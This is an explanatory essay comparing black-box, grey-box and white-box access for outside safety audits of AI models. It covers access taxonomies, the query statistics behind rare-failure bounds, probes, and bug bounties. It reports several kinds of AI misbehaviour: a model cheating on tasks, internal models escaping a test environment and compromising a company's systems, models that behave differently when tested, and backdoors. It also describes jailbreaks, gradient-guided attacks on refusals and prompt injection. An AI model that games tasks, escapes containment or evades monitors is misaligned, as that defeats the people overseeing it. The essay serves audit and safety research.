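# White-box and black-box access for outside safety scrutiny of AI models

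## What outside reviewers can be given, from chat queries to weights

External scrutiny of an AI model is done by people who do not work for the company that built it, including those at government institutes, universities, nonprofits and commercial auditors. They may want to know whether the model can help with a cyberattack, whether it deceives its users, or how easily someone can get around its safeguards. If the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, anyone can download them and examine them for as long as they like. Many commercial models are closed, which means the weights stay on the company's servers and outsiders can do only what the company allows.

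The value of an outside team's safety assessment of a closed model depends on what the team can do with the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a "railfree" version, with safeguards removed, through an API (an interface for sending requests from one program to another). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and it received a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire.

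With this access, METR could set the model software tasks and catch it cheating on them. It cheated often enough to spoil METR's estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if each cheat counted as a failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as a success. METR also worried that further training might only make models better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, and it wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot settle this because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

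*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators have typically tested versions of a model through an API, without access to the developer's live internal systems. How much more access they need has long been disputed, and much of the disagreement is about what there is to examine inside a model.

### One prompt through a language model

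When a model is given the prompt "How do I pick a lock?", the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and combines them using the model's *weights*, which are numbers learned in training that stay the same for every prompt, and passes new lists to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called *activations*, change with each prompt. Anyone who has the weight file can run, inspect and alter the model.

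A tester who can read a model's activations can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects some property, such as deception, from those numbers. A tester who can also change the activations can try *steering*, which means adding or suppressing a direction in them and watching how the model's behaviour changes.

After the last layer the model produces one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Imagine a vocabulary of only three tokens. "I", the start of "I can't help with that", scores 4; "Sure" scores 1; "The" scores 0. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

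p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

Here z(t) is the score of token t, and the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The probabilities are 93.6% for "I", 4.7% for "Sure" and 1.7% for "The". Their natural logarithms, about −0.07, −3.07 and −4.07, are the *log-probabilities*. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

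Someone who sees only the text will meet an answer that opens with "Sure" about once in twenty tries, and could easily give up after ten. Someone who sees log-probabilities reads the 4.7% off a single query. For an opening with a chance of one in a million the difference is between one query and several million. (An answer that opens with "Sure" may still turn out harmless, so the number is a lead and not a finding.)

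A *gradient* measures how much a small change in an input, an activation or a weight would change the output. In the example, raising the score of "Sure" by 0.01 would raise its log-probability by about 0.0095. Applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers gives a similar figure for every activation, every weight and every number in the embedded prompt. The figures for the prompt can guide a search for wording that makes "Sure" more likely, which is one way to attack a model's refusals.

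The figures for the weights make *fine-tuning* possible: further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. At each step the software computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the wanted answers, and moves every weight slightly so as to reduce it:

new weight = old weight − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to that weight)

The constant η sets the step size. The loss is usually the negative log-probability of the desired token, so training on answers that begin with "Sure" raises that 4.7% probability. Training requires computing gradients, but the person who supplies the examples doesn't need to see them.

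### From black box to white box

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using colour terms from software testing. With *black-box access*, the tester can only choose inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information or control, such as log-probabilities or selected activations, and how much a developer exposes can vary widely. *White-box access* is full access to weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to fine-tune the model.

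They also introduced two terms. *De facto white-box access* lets the tester run any internal test through an interface but not copy the weights. *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the model was built and used, including the training data, source code, documents, deployment details and results of the developer's own tests. A developer can combine it with any of the other kinds of access. Its value varies a great deal, since an auditor learns much less from a short public summary of a model than from the full records of its training.

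The table condenses the one in which Casper and colleagues matched tests to access.

| Test or operation | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks borrowed from another model, searches without gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
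| Attacks guided by gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks on activations, study of internal mechanisms | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of methods, data and source code; tests planned around the developer's own results | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The columns for de facto white-box and white-box access differ only in the last row, copying the weights, which is not a test. By this accounting, no measurement an auditor might want to make requires a copy of the weights. This assumes an ideal interface, though, and Casper and colleagues describe designing one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure as an open problem.

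The grey-box column is narrower than the paper's definition of grey-box access. It covers only one common case, a tester who sees output probabilities. A tester who also received activations would still count as grey-box and could train a probe on them.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, draws the lines differently. Its grey-box investigator has the records of a deployed system (logs, prompts, and traces of the tools an AI agent used) but no access to the model's internals. The typical example is a business that runs another company's model. Its white-box access includes the training data and the training pipeline, which Casper and colleagues would class as outside-the-box. Two investigations described as "grey-box" may therefore have involved very different kinds of access.

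### Access as model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a finer scheme, limited to tests of whether a model has abilities that could cause serious harm. It treats access to the model, information about it and the time allowed separately, because a developer can be generous with one and restrictive with another. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, a team can make little use of extensive training records or of a method it must first build and debug.

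The scheme has three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the access of the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions saved during training; a version without harmlessness training; chain of thought; safety filters switched on or off | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from training; the developer's assertions about its own tests; description and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
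| AL2 | Fine-tuning on custom data; control over how the software picks tokens; log-probabilities; responses of safety filters | Methods behind the developer's tests; tool configurations and settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss; full access to safety filters | Detailed breakdown of training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

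The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, and it distinguishes "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues read AL1, AL2 and AL3 as matching those three standards, but acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways. METR's access to the GPT-5.6 Sol model itself was close to AL1. METR's list of what it received does not include log-probabilities, gradients or fine-tuning.

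The two schemes classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues count it as a white-box technique, available only to testers with white-box or de facto white-box access. The January taxonomy counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box. This distinction is sensible because using a custom loss function requires much more control over the internal computation. When fine-tuning on custom data, the tester supplies examples, the developer's servers run their usual training procedure, and the tester can then query the changed model. With a custom loss function, the tester also decides what the training optimises, and could, for instance, penalise a particular pattern of activations as well as wrong answers.

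I would not call either usage wrong, but the choice affects how one reads the evidence.

If fine-tuning on a few examples exposes a flaw that queries missed, that counts as a result for white-box access under one scheme and for grey-box access under the other. It is therefore safer to say that reviewers fine-tuned the model than to call their access white-box or grey-box.

According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January. That has started to change. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for Goodfire to analyse model internals, and says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work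 because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### Computation, custody and permission

Discussions of "giving access to the weights" tend to merge three questions: which computation a test requires, who holds the weight file, and who may permit or stop the test.

People can work with a model's weights without having a copy of them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, an example that Casper and colleagues use, lets customers change a model's weights while the file stays with OpenAI, which decides what customers may do. In a secure room on the developer's premises, an auditor could work on the weights directly without taking them away. Keeping the file on the developer's systems does not by itself keep the weights secret. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little of use to a thief, whereas certain products of weights and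 activations might allow someone to reconstruct the parameters.

An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside a developer's premises and systems, may still have little access to a model. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments, the investigators could not query the model involved, so they had less than black-box access to it.

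Permission also extends to what an evaluator may publish, and the limits a developer sets are unrelated to whether a test needs gradients. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six evaluators working within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

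Publishing weights differs from giving them privately to an auditor, and an objection to the first does not necessarily apply to the second. Publication is irreversible. OpenAI notes in the model card (published documentation) for its open-weight gpt-oss models that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and the company could not revoke access or add further safeguards. A private copy goes to a known recipient under a contract, and the developer can demand its return or sue over a leak. If the copy sits on the auditor's own machines, those protections are legal, not technical, which is a reason to prefer a secure room.

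Different answers to these questions lead to four positions on access. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires white-box and outside-the-box access, not queries alone. Others would build on testing through queries, with bounties for people who report flaws and legal protection for those who look for them in good faith. Advocates of open weights want developers to publish the weights so that anyone can run any test. Advocates of *structured access*, an arrangement that controls who may do what with a model, want outsiders to run tests on a model's internals without receiving a copy of the weights.

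## The case that querying a model is not enough

When Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that querying a model is not enough, every outside audit of a leading closed model that they knew of had relied on queries, supplemented at most by some documents. They worried that this practice would become a norm. Google had already lobbied in that direction in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues give several reasons for wanting more than queries, some much stronger than others.

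### What a clean run of queries can establish

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a tester picks some and generalises from them. This can prove that the model sometimes fails, but a good answer does not rule out failure on another input or another try. Casper and colleagues conclude that, without added assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

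With the right assumptions, clean queries do support a definite conclusion. Suppose a tester draws n conversations at random, independently of one another, from the same pool as real use, and the model fails in a fraction p of that pool. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30,000 clean queries the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. A service with 10 million similar conversations a day could therefore fail up to 1,000 times a day without contradicting the test. (The true number may be zero, since the bound is a ceiling and not an estimate.)

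| Clean, independent queries | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows in 10 million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Most safety tests fall near the top of this table. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports evaluations of a million samples on school mathematics problems. Even where a model made no mistakes, it gives an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million. (The formula above would give 3 per million; the higher figure fits a stricter confidence level.) Whether such a bound is low enough depends on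 the type of failure. A rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent for clumsy political answers but disastrous for working nerve agent recipes.

The assumptions are easy to violate. If 30,000 queries are rewordings of the same 300 questions, they are not independent, and the valid bound may be closer to 1 in 100.

Test inputs may also differ from real ones. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses models that misbehave only on a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. Snow could be such a trigger for a self-driving car that meets little of it in testing and is then sold to an owner in a snowy region. If a trigger appears in one test query per million but one real conversation per hundred, a run of 30,000 test queries has about a 3% chance of including it, and a tester would need about 3 million queries for a 95% chance. Ten million real conversations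 would contain it about 100,000 times. A model that can distinguish tests from real use is an extreme case, because the signs of real use are the trigger.

Srivastava's result is much weaker against testers who choose each query based on earlier answers. To recover the large gap between test and use, Srivastava has to assume a cryptographically protected trigger that no efficient tester could find. Many real triggers, such as snow, have no such protection, and a tester who thinks of one can test the model under that condition.

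Adversaries also break the assumptions, because they do not choose their inputs at random. Someone who finds one wording that gets past a model's refusals can use it every time and share it, even if it is very rare in ordinary traffic. Attacks guided by gradients can also find strings that no ordinary user would type.

Testers can do better than counting failures. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad answer, even if the model had answered well when they tried it. They found that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in size by roughly the same factor. If the worst query in 100 has a chance of 10^−6 of producing harmful instructions, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The worst in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the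 worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. When they used 900 queries to forecast risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure.

Their method still needs test queries from the same pool as real ones, and their misuse experiments left out attackers who adapt. In most experiments, they computed the probabilities from the model's log-probabilities, because estimating very small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. So even this answer to the statistical problem works best with slightly more than black-box access.

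### Filters, chosen inputs and developers who know the test

A commercial AI system usually consists of a model and filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues object that a black-box tester cannot study these parts separately. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests produce five harmful answers. The model might comply with half of the requests while a filter stops 99% of the resulting answers, or it might comply with 1% while a filter stops half. The tester sees five harmful answers in both cases, but if someone bypasses the filter, the first system gives 500 and the second gives ten.

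This is a good argument against testing only the finished product, but it doesn't justify access to weights, because a developer can switch the filters off for the tester. Charnock and colleagues count access without filters as black-box access, and METR had something close to it with the version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards.

Casper and colleagues also point out that the results of a query test depend on which queries the tester chooses. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way that other inputs would expose. Deeper access does not remove this problem, because an auditor who trains probes on activations must also choose which conversations to record and what to look for.

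The choice of inputs becomes a more serious problem if the developer knows which inputs the auditor uses. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recount a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scams in Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements that came up, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

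Godinot and colleagues worked out how little cheating such a deception can take. They consider a model that gives yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, and an auditor who compares the approval rates of two groups. If the true gap is d and the auditor tolerates a gap of t, a cheating provider must change at least

(d − t) × (number of queries about the smaller group)

answers, rounded up. In an audit of 400 queries, 200 for each group, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes two changed answers. An auditor could plant queries to which they already know the model's true answer. With 20 of these among the 400, and even if the provider cannot recognise them, the chance of catching two changed answers is 1 − (1 − 2/400)^20, or about 10%.

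Their remedy needs no internal access. The provider must answer a much larger set of queries, and a cryptographic protocol hides which of them count towards the audit. To cheat, the provider would have to falsify far more answers, at a greater risk of detection. The provider has to take part in the protocol, which a regulator could order but a university team could not.

Access to a model's internals can also help detect false reports. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the decision while looking plausible. They trained detectors to spot the false reports. Detectors given only the yes-or-no decision scored 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries and however much computing power they had. Adding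 the model's raw score and activations raised the detectors' average to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

That is a real gain, but it does not reliably show whether a developer is lying. It also assumes that the activations are genuine. If the developer runs the interface the auditor uses to read them, the auditor still has to trust the developer, although faking convincing activations is harder than falsely answering yes.

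### Explanations and repairs

An auditor who cannot look inside a model can ask it why it gave an answer, but Casper and colleagues warn that language models' explanations tend not to match their actual reasoning. Later evidence is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. They then changed one or two details of each case and had other models predict the original model's new answer, with and without the explanation. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

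Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Such explanations are unreliable, so an auditor should test them rather than trust them, and queries are often enough for that. Mayne and colleagues exposed this one by asking the model a second question, without looking at any activations.

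Casper and colleagues' last complaint is that an auditor can learn little from a bad output about what caused it or how to fix it. If the auditor has only the failing examples, the obvious fix is to train the model on them, which may leave the underlying flaw in place or create new ones. Methods that examine the model's internals could trace the failure to particular components. This seems a weaker reason than the others for giving outsiders access, since the developer already has the weights and can diagnose the failure once someone supplies the prompt. The reason is stronger after the fix, when an outsider wants to know whether the developer has removed the flaw or only trained the model to pass the reported examples.

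### What evidence of absence would look like

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' biases, to illustrate what access to a model's internals could add. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model will respond differently to users who say they are liberal and users who say they are conservative.

An auditor who can only query a model learns how it behaves only in the cases they try. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a fairly careful example of this kind of testing, varied whether the user disclosed a political identity, whether the user stated an opinion and whether the model had a persona to play. It took the identities from nine American political types defined by the Pew Research Center. Because the identities were all American, a model that passed every test might still pander to a voter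 in France.

With internal access, the auditor could record the model's activations during many conversations and train a classifier to tell liberal users from conservative ones. The model computes its answers from its activations, so if they held no trace of the user's politics, the answers could not depend on the user's politics, whatever the user asked. Casper and colleagues write that a classifier's failure to separate the two groups would therefore be stronger evidence that the model reliably avoids this type of sycophancy.

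If a classifier cannot find a user's politics in a model's activations, an auditor can conclude that the model does not use them only under certain assumptions. The simplest version of the argument assumes that the information is absent, which is false if the user typed "I'm a conservative". In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that models of the standard design turn different input texts into different internal representations, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations. The auditor must therefore assume that if the classifier cannot extract the information, the rest of the model cannot either, which is a large assumption when the classifier is a simple linear probe. The auditor also has to look in the right layers and collect conversations that cover the many ways people reveal their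 politics, so the problem of choosing inputs returns.

The clean result may be rare anyway. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models were asked to guess study participants' political views from past conversations. The models often declined, but when they guessed, participants mostly found the descriptions accurate. If a model can describe a user's politics, a decent classifier should find them in its activations. Finding them would not show that the model panders, since it might register that a user is conservative and still answer as it would answer anyone. The auditor would also have to alter that signal and see whether the answer changed, which is a harder experiment than the one in the example.

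A model cleared of one type of sycophancy may still show another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared pandering on facts with pandering on opinions. Probes trained on one type worked almost as well on the other in Google's Gemma-3-12B, but much worse in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

The example therefore does not prove absence. A strong classifier's failure at every layer would still be worth knowing about, because it could mislead in different ways than a set of queries could.

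### If internal methods give no guarantees either

Internal methods give no guarantees either. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a large class of networks, whoever trains the network can plant a flaw that even someone with all the weights cannot detect. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on the activations of large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training data but averaged 0.67 on new kinds.

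Auditors cannot tell from a model's weights how the developer chose them. A developer can train many models and submit the one that happens to look best in an audit. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), this would go undetected under most levels of disclosure, even if auditors retrained the submitted model from its own code and data. To detect it, auditors would need the developer to register beforehand how it will choose a model, and then check the code and data against that plan.

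Srivastava's formal comparison of the two kinds of testing also makes internal methods look somewhat better than they are. It assumes the white-box tester has a probe of known quality and may use samples from real deployment, which the black-box tester never sees.

Despite this objection, a tester with white-box access can still run every query that a black-box tester can, and can run other tests as well. The access can still mislead someone who relies on it too heavily. On one kind of lie, Goyal and colleagues' detectors did slightly worse with activations than with log-probabilities alone. Query tests rely on the assumption that their inputs resemble the ones that matter, while probes rely on the assumption that they can detect the information the model uses. An auditor with both kinds of results is less exposed to an error in either assumption, at least when the two don't fail together.

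Access to a model's internals may also help evaluators estimate how often rare failures occur. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) used internal signals to find partial answers that seemed to be heading towards a failure, and directed more of the sampling to them. This gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling.

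Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated a small network's average output without sampling. They used its weights to calculate approximately how its activations would be distributed, layer by layer. In some cases this beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 for the same amount of computation, and the advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. But the networks had random weights and random inputs, and nobody has shown that the method works for a trained language model. For now, the result justifies funding research but not demanding access.

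### What Casper and colleagues conclude

Casper and colleagues draw two conclusions, both weaker than the title of their paper. First, auditors should disclose the access they had and the methods they used, because nobody can interpret the results otherwise. Second, white-box and outside-the-box access permit substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone, so audits meant to be more thorough should come with more access.

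The first conclusion holds even if queries are usually enough, because the five harmful answers in the filter example mean little to a reader who does not know whether the filters were on. The second conclusion follows from the range of tests that deeper access allows, though measuring how much those tests find in practice requires experiments.

Casper and colleagues also write that white-box and thorough outside-the-box access are "necessary but not sufficient for rigor", which comes close to the title. This goes too far as a general rule. When Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, access to internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger set of queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest detectors. Because such a gap is a property of the model's outputs, an auditor can study it rigorously without seeing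 any activations, as long as the developer reports the outputs honestly.

The argument does not require developers to publish model weights, which can stay on their servers while auditors run tests. Half of what Casper and colleagues ask for is data and documents, which are not in the weights. They also warn that a poor audit can be worse than none if it leads the public or a regulator to trust a system without good reason.

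Whether queries are enough depends on what claim an audit has to support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) ties the access an auditor needs to the level of assurance sought. Charnock and colleagues, writing in the same month, do something similar for tests of dangerous capabilities. They judge that their lowest access level, AL1, supports only basic assurance and will probably reveal only obvious vulnerabilities. AL2 allows more targeted tests, and they think companies could offer it now. They expect the most accurate results from AL3, the deepest level. They also doubt that a developer can make up for shallow access by sharing a lot of information, because some hidden triggers would remain very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who had the whole training set.

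A single query can show that a model is able to give dangerous instructions. About 30,000 independent queries that produce no such instructions support the claim that the model gives them less than once in 10,000 similar conversations. Nobody can yet support the claim that no input will make a large language model give those instructions, even with full access to the model.

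## The case for testing through queries, bounties and legal protection

AI systems harm people mostly through their outputs and actions, such as giving instructions for a weapon or deleting a customer database. A tester with an ordinary account works with the same system as its users, including the filters, the developer's standing instructions and the model's tools, while someone with the weight file has only the model.

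The difference can be large. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters against *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the filters 86% of them succeeded, and with the filters 4.4% did. An auditor who had only the weights would have measured the first figure, about twenty times too high for a customer of the filtered system. (It is the right figure for a thief who has stolen the weights.)

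Outsiders can also send the same prompts to one model after another. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports results from 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws. 0DIN had 130 working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8, and 11 for Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release in June 2026. The drop from 91 to 11 may overstate the progress, because 0DIN had not yet developed any jailbreaks for the new model.

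A developer's safety team is small compared with the public. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found after release, including safeguards that worked less well in languages with little training data. A company might not employ anyone who speaks those languages.

AI systems now do much of the searching too. In AuditBench, a collection of models trained to hide flaws, some of the most successful tools for an AI investigator used only queries. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) describes how Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help. Hacktron attacked a company's computers rather than testing a model's behaviour, but the case gives an idea of how much a few outsiders can now attempt.

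Finally, a tester who only sends queries has no copy of the model's weights to lose. Attackers may still try to extract weights through an interface, but ordinary customers already pose that risk. Google's bounty programme covers such attacks, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws.

In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google made an extreme version of this case, claiming that checks such as input/output auditing would always beat access to source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right about language models, because their source code describes how the layers combine numbers and reveals little about what a model has learned. But this doesn't show that queries beat access to weights or activations. Even for code, "always" is too strong, because a developer can build in a feature that users would struggle to find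 with queries.

### How a bounty programme works

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws and report them to the company. A flaw-disclosure programme follows much the same procedure but doesn't have to pay reporters. Both come from computer security, where *FLARE-AI* counts thousands of organisations with such programmes and millions of volunteer researchers.

The company first publishes rules for testers and a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw that the company wants to hear about. Anyone who follows the rules and stays within the scope has permission to attack the system. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. Its scope excludes jailbreaks but includes *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that someone else's AI agent will read.

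A tester who finds a flaw reports the steps that produce it. The company's staff triage the report by repeating the steps, judging how serious the flaw is and passing it to the team that can fix it. If they confirm the flaw, the company fixes it and pays the tester. Some programmes then let the tester publish, while others require secrecy.

OpenAI requires a prompt injection attack to work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is far too strict. A hidden text that hijacks one agent in twenty would still hijack about 50 of every 1,000 agents that read it. The rule saves OpenAI's staff some work, because five attempts give them at least a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed if it works half the time, while an attack that works one time in twenty takes 59 attempts. But that saving is small if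 software can run the attempts.

### What testers have found

In Anthropic's first bounty for breaking its filters, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, even with a reward of up to $15,000 on offer. However, the prototype filters refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

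In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version of the system online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing.

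If Anthropic had closed the trial after five days, it would have reported a clean result. The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer counted and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, but a real attacker has no deadline. Bounties can also come before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced one in May 2025 for filters the company had not yet deployed.

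OpenAI's largest rewards go to conventional security flaws. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* counted 209 rewarded reports between April 2023 and March 2025, and *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the maximum rose again in November 2026. The safety programme looks smaller, as the forum post found six rewarded reports over the preceding three months, with an average payment of $250, the minimum. The post's most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects.

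OpenAI pays more in a separate programme for biological risks, where in July it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. There are good reasons not to publish a method for extracting help with biological weapons. But because of the approval requirement, the claim that anyone with an account can take part is weakest for the most serious risks, and the non-disclosure agreement lets OpenAI decide what the public learns about the results.

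A report by Amazon researchers had much larger consequences than any of these. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the researchers found prompts that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

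After queries exposed the behaviour, further queries helped show how serious it was. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could write the same demonstration. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the finding, judged the behaviour more useful to defenders than to attackers. About 100 security professionals signed a letter against the controls. Restoring the models took nearly three weeks, partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

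Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate 0 today, because every scanner now detects it. To rate a jailbreak this way, an assessor has to try the same task on rival models and tools, which requires no access to anyone's weights.

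### Terms of service, bans and the safe-harbour proposal

Many such tests break a service's rules. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), companies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. Researchers who did so anyway risked a ban or a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

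An account ban can end more than one project, because a researcher's other work may depend on that account. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on informal discussions with people in the field, report that fear of a ban leads some researchers to test milder attacks than the ones they think important, and some to share their findings only with close contacts.

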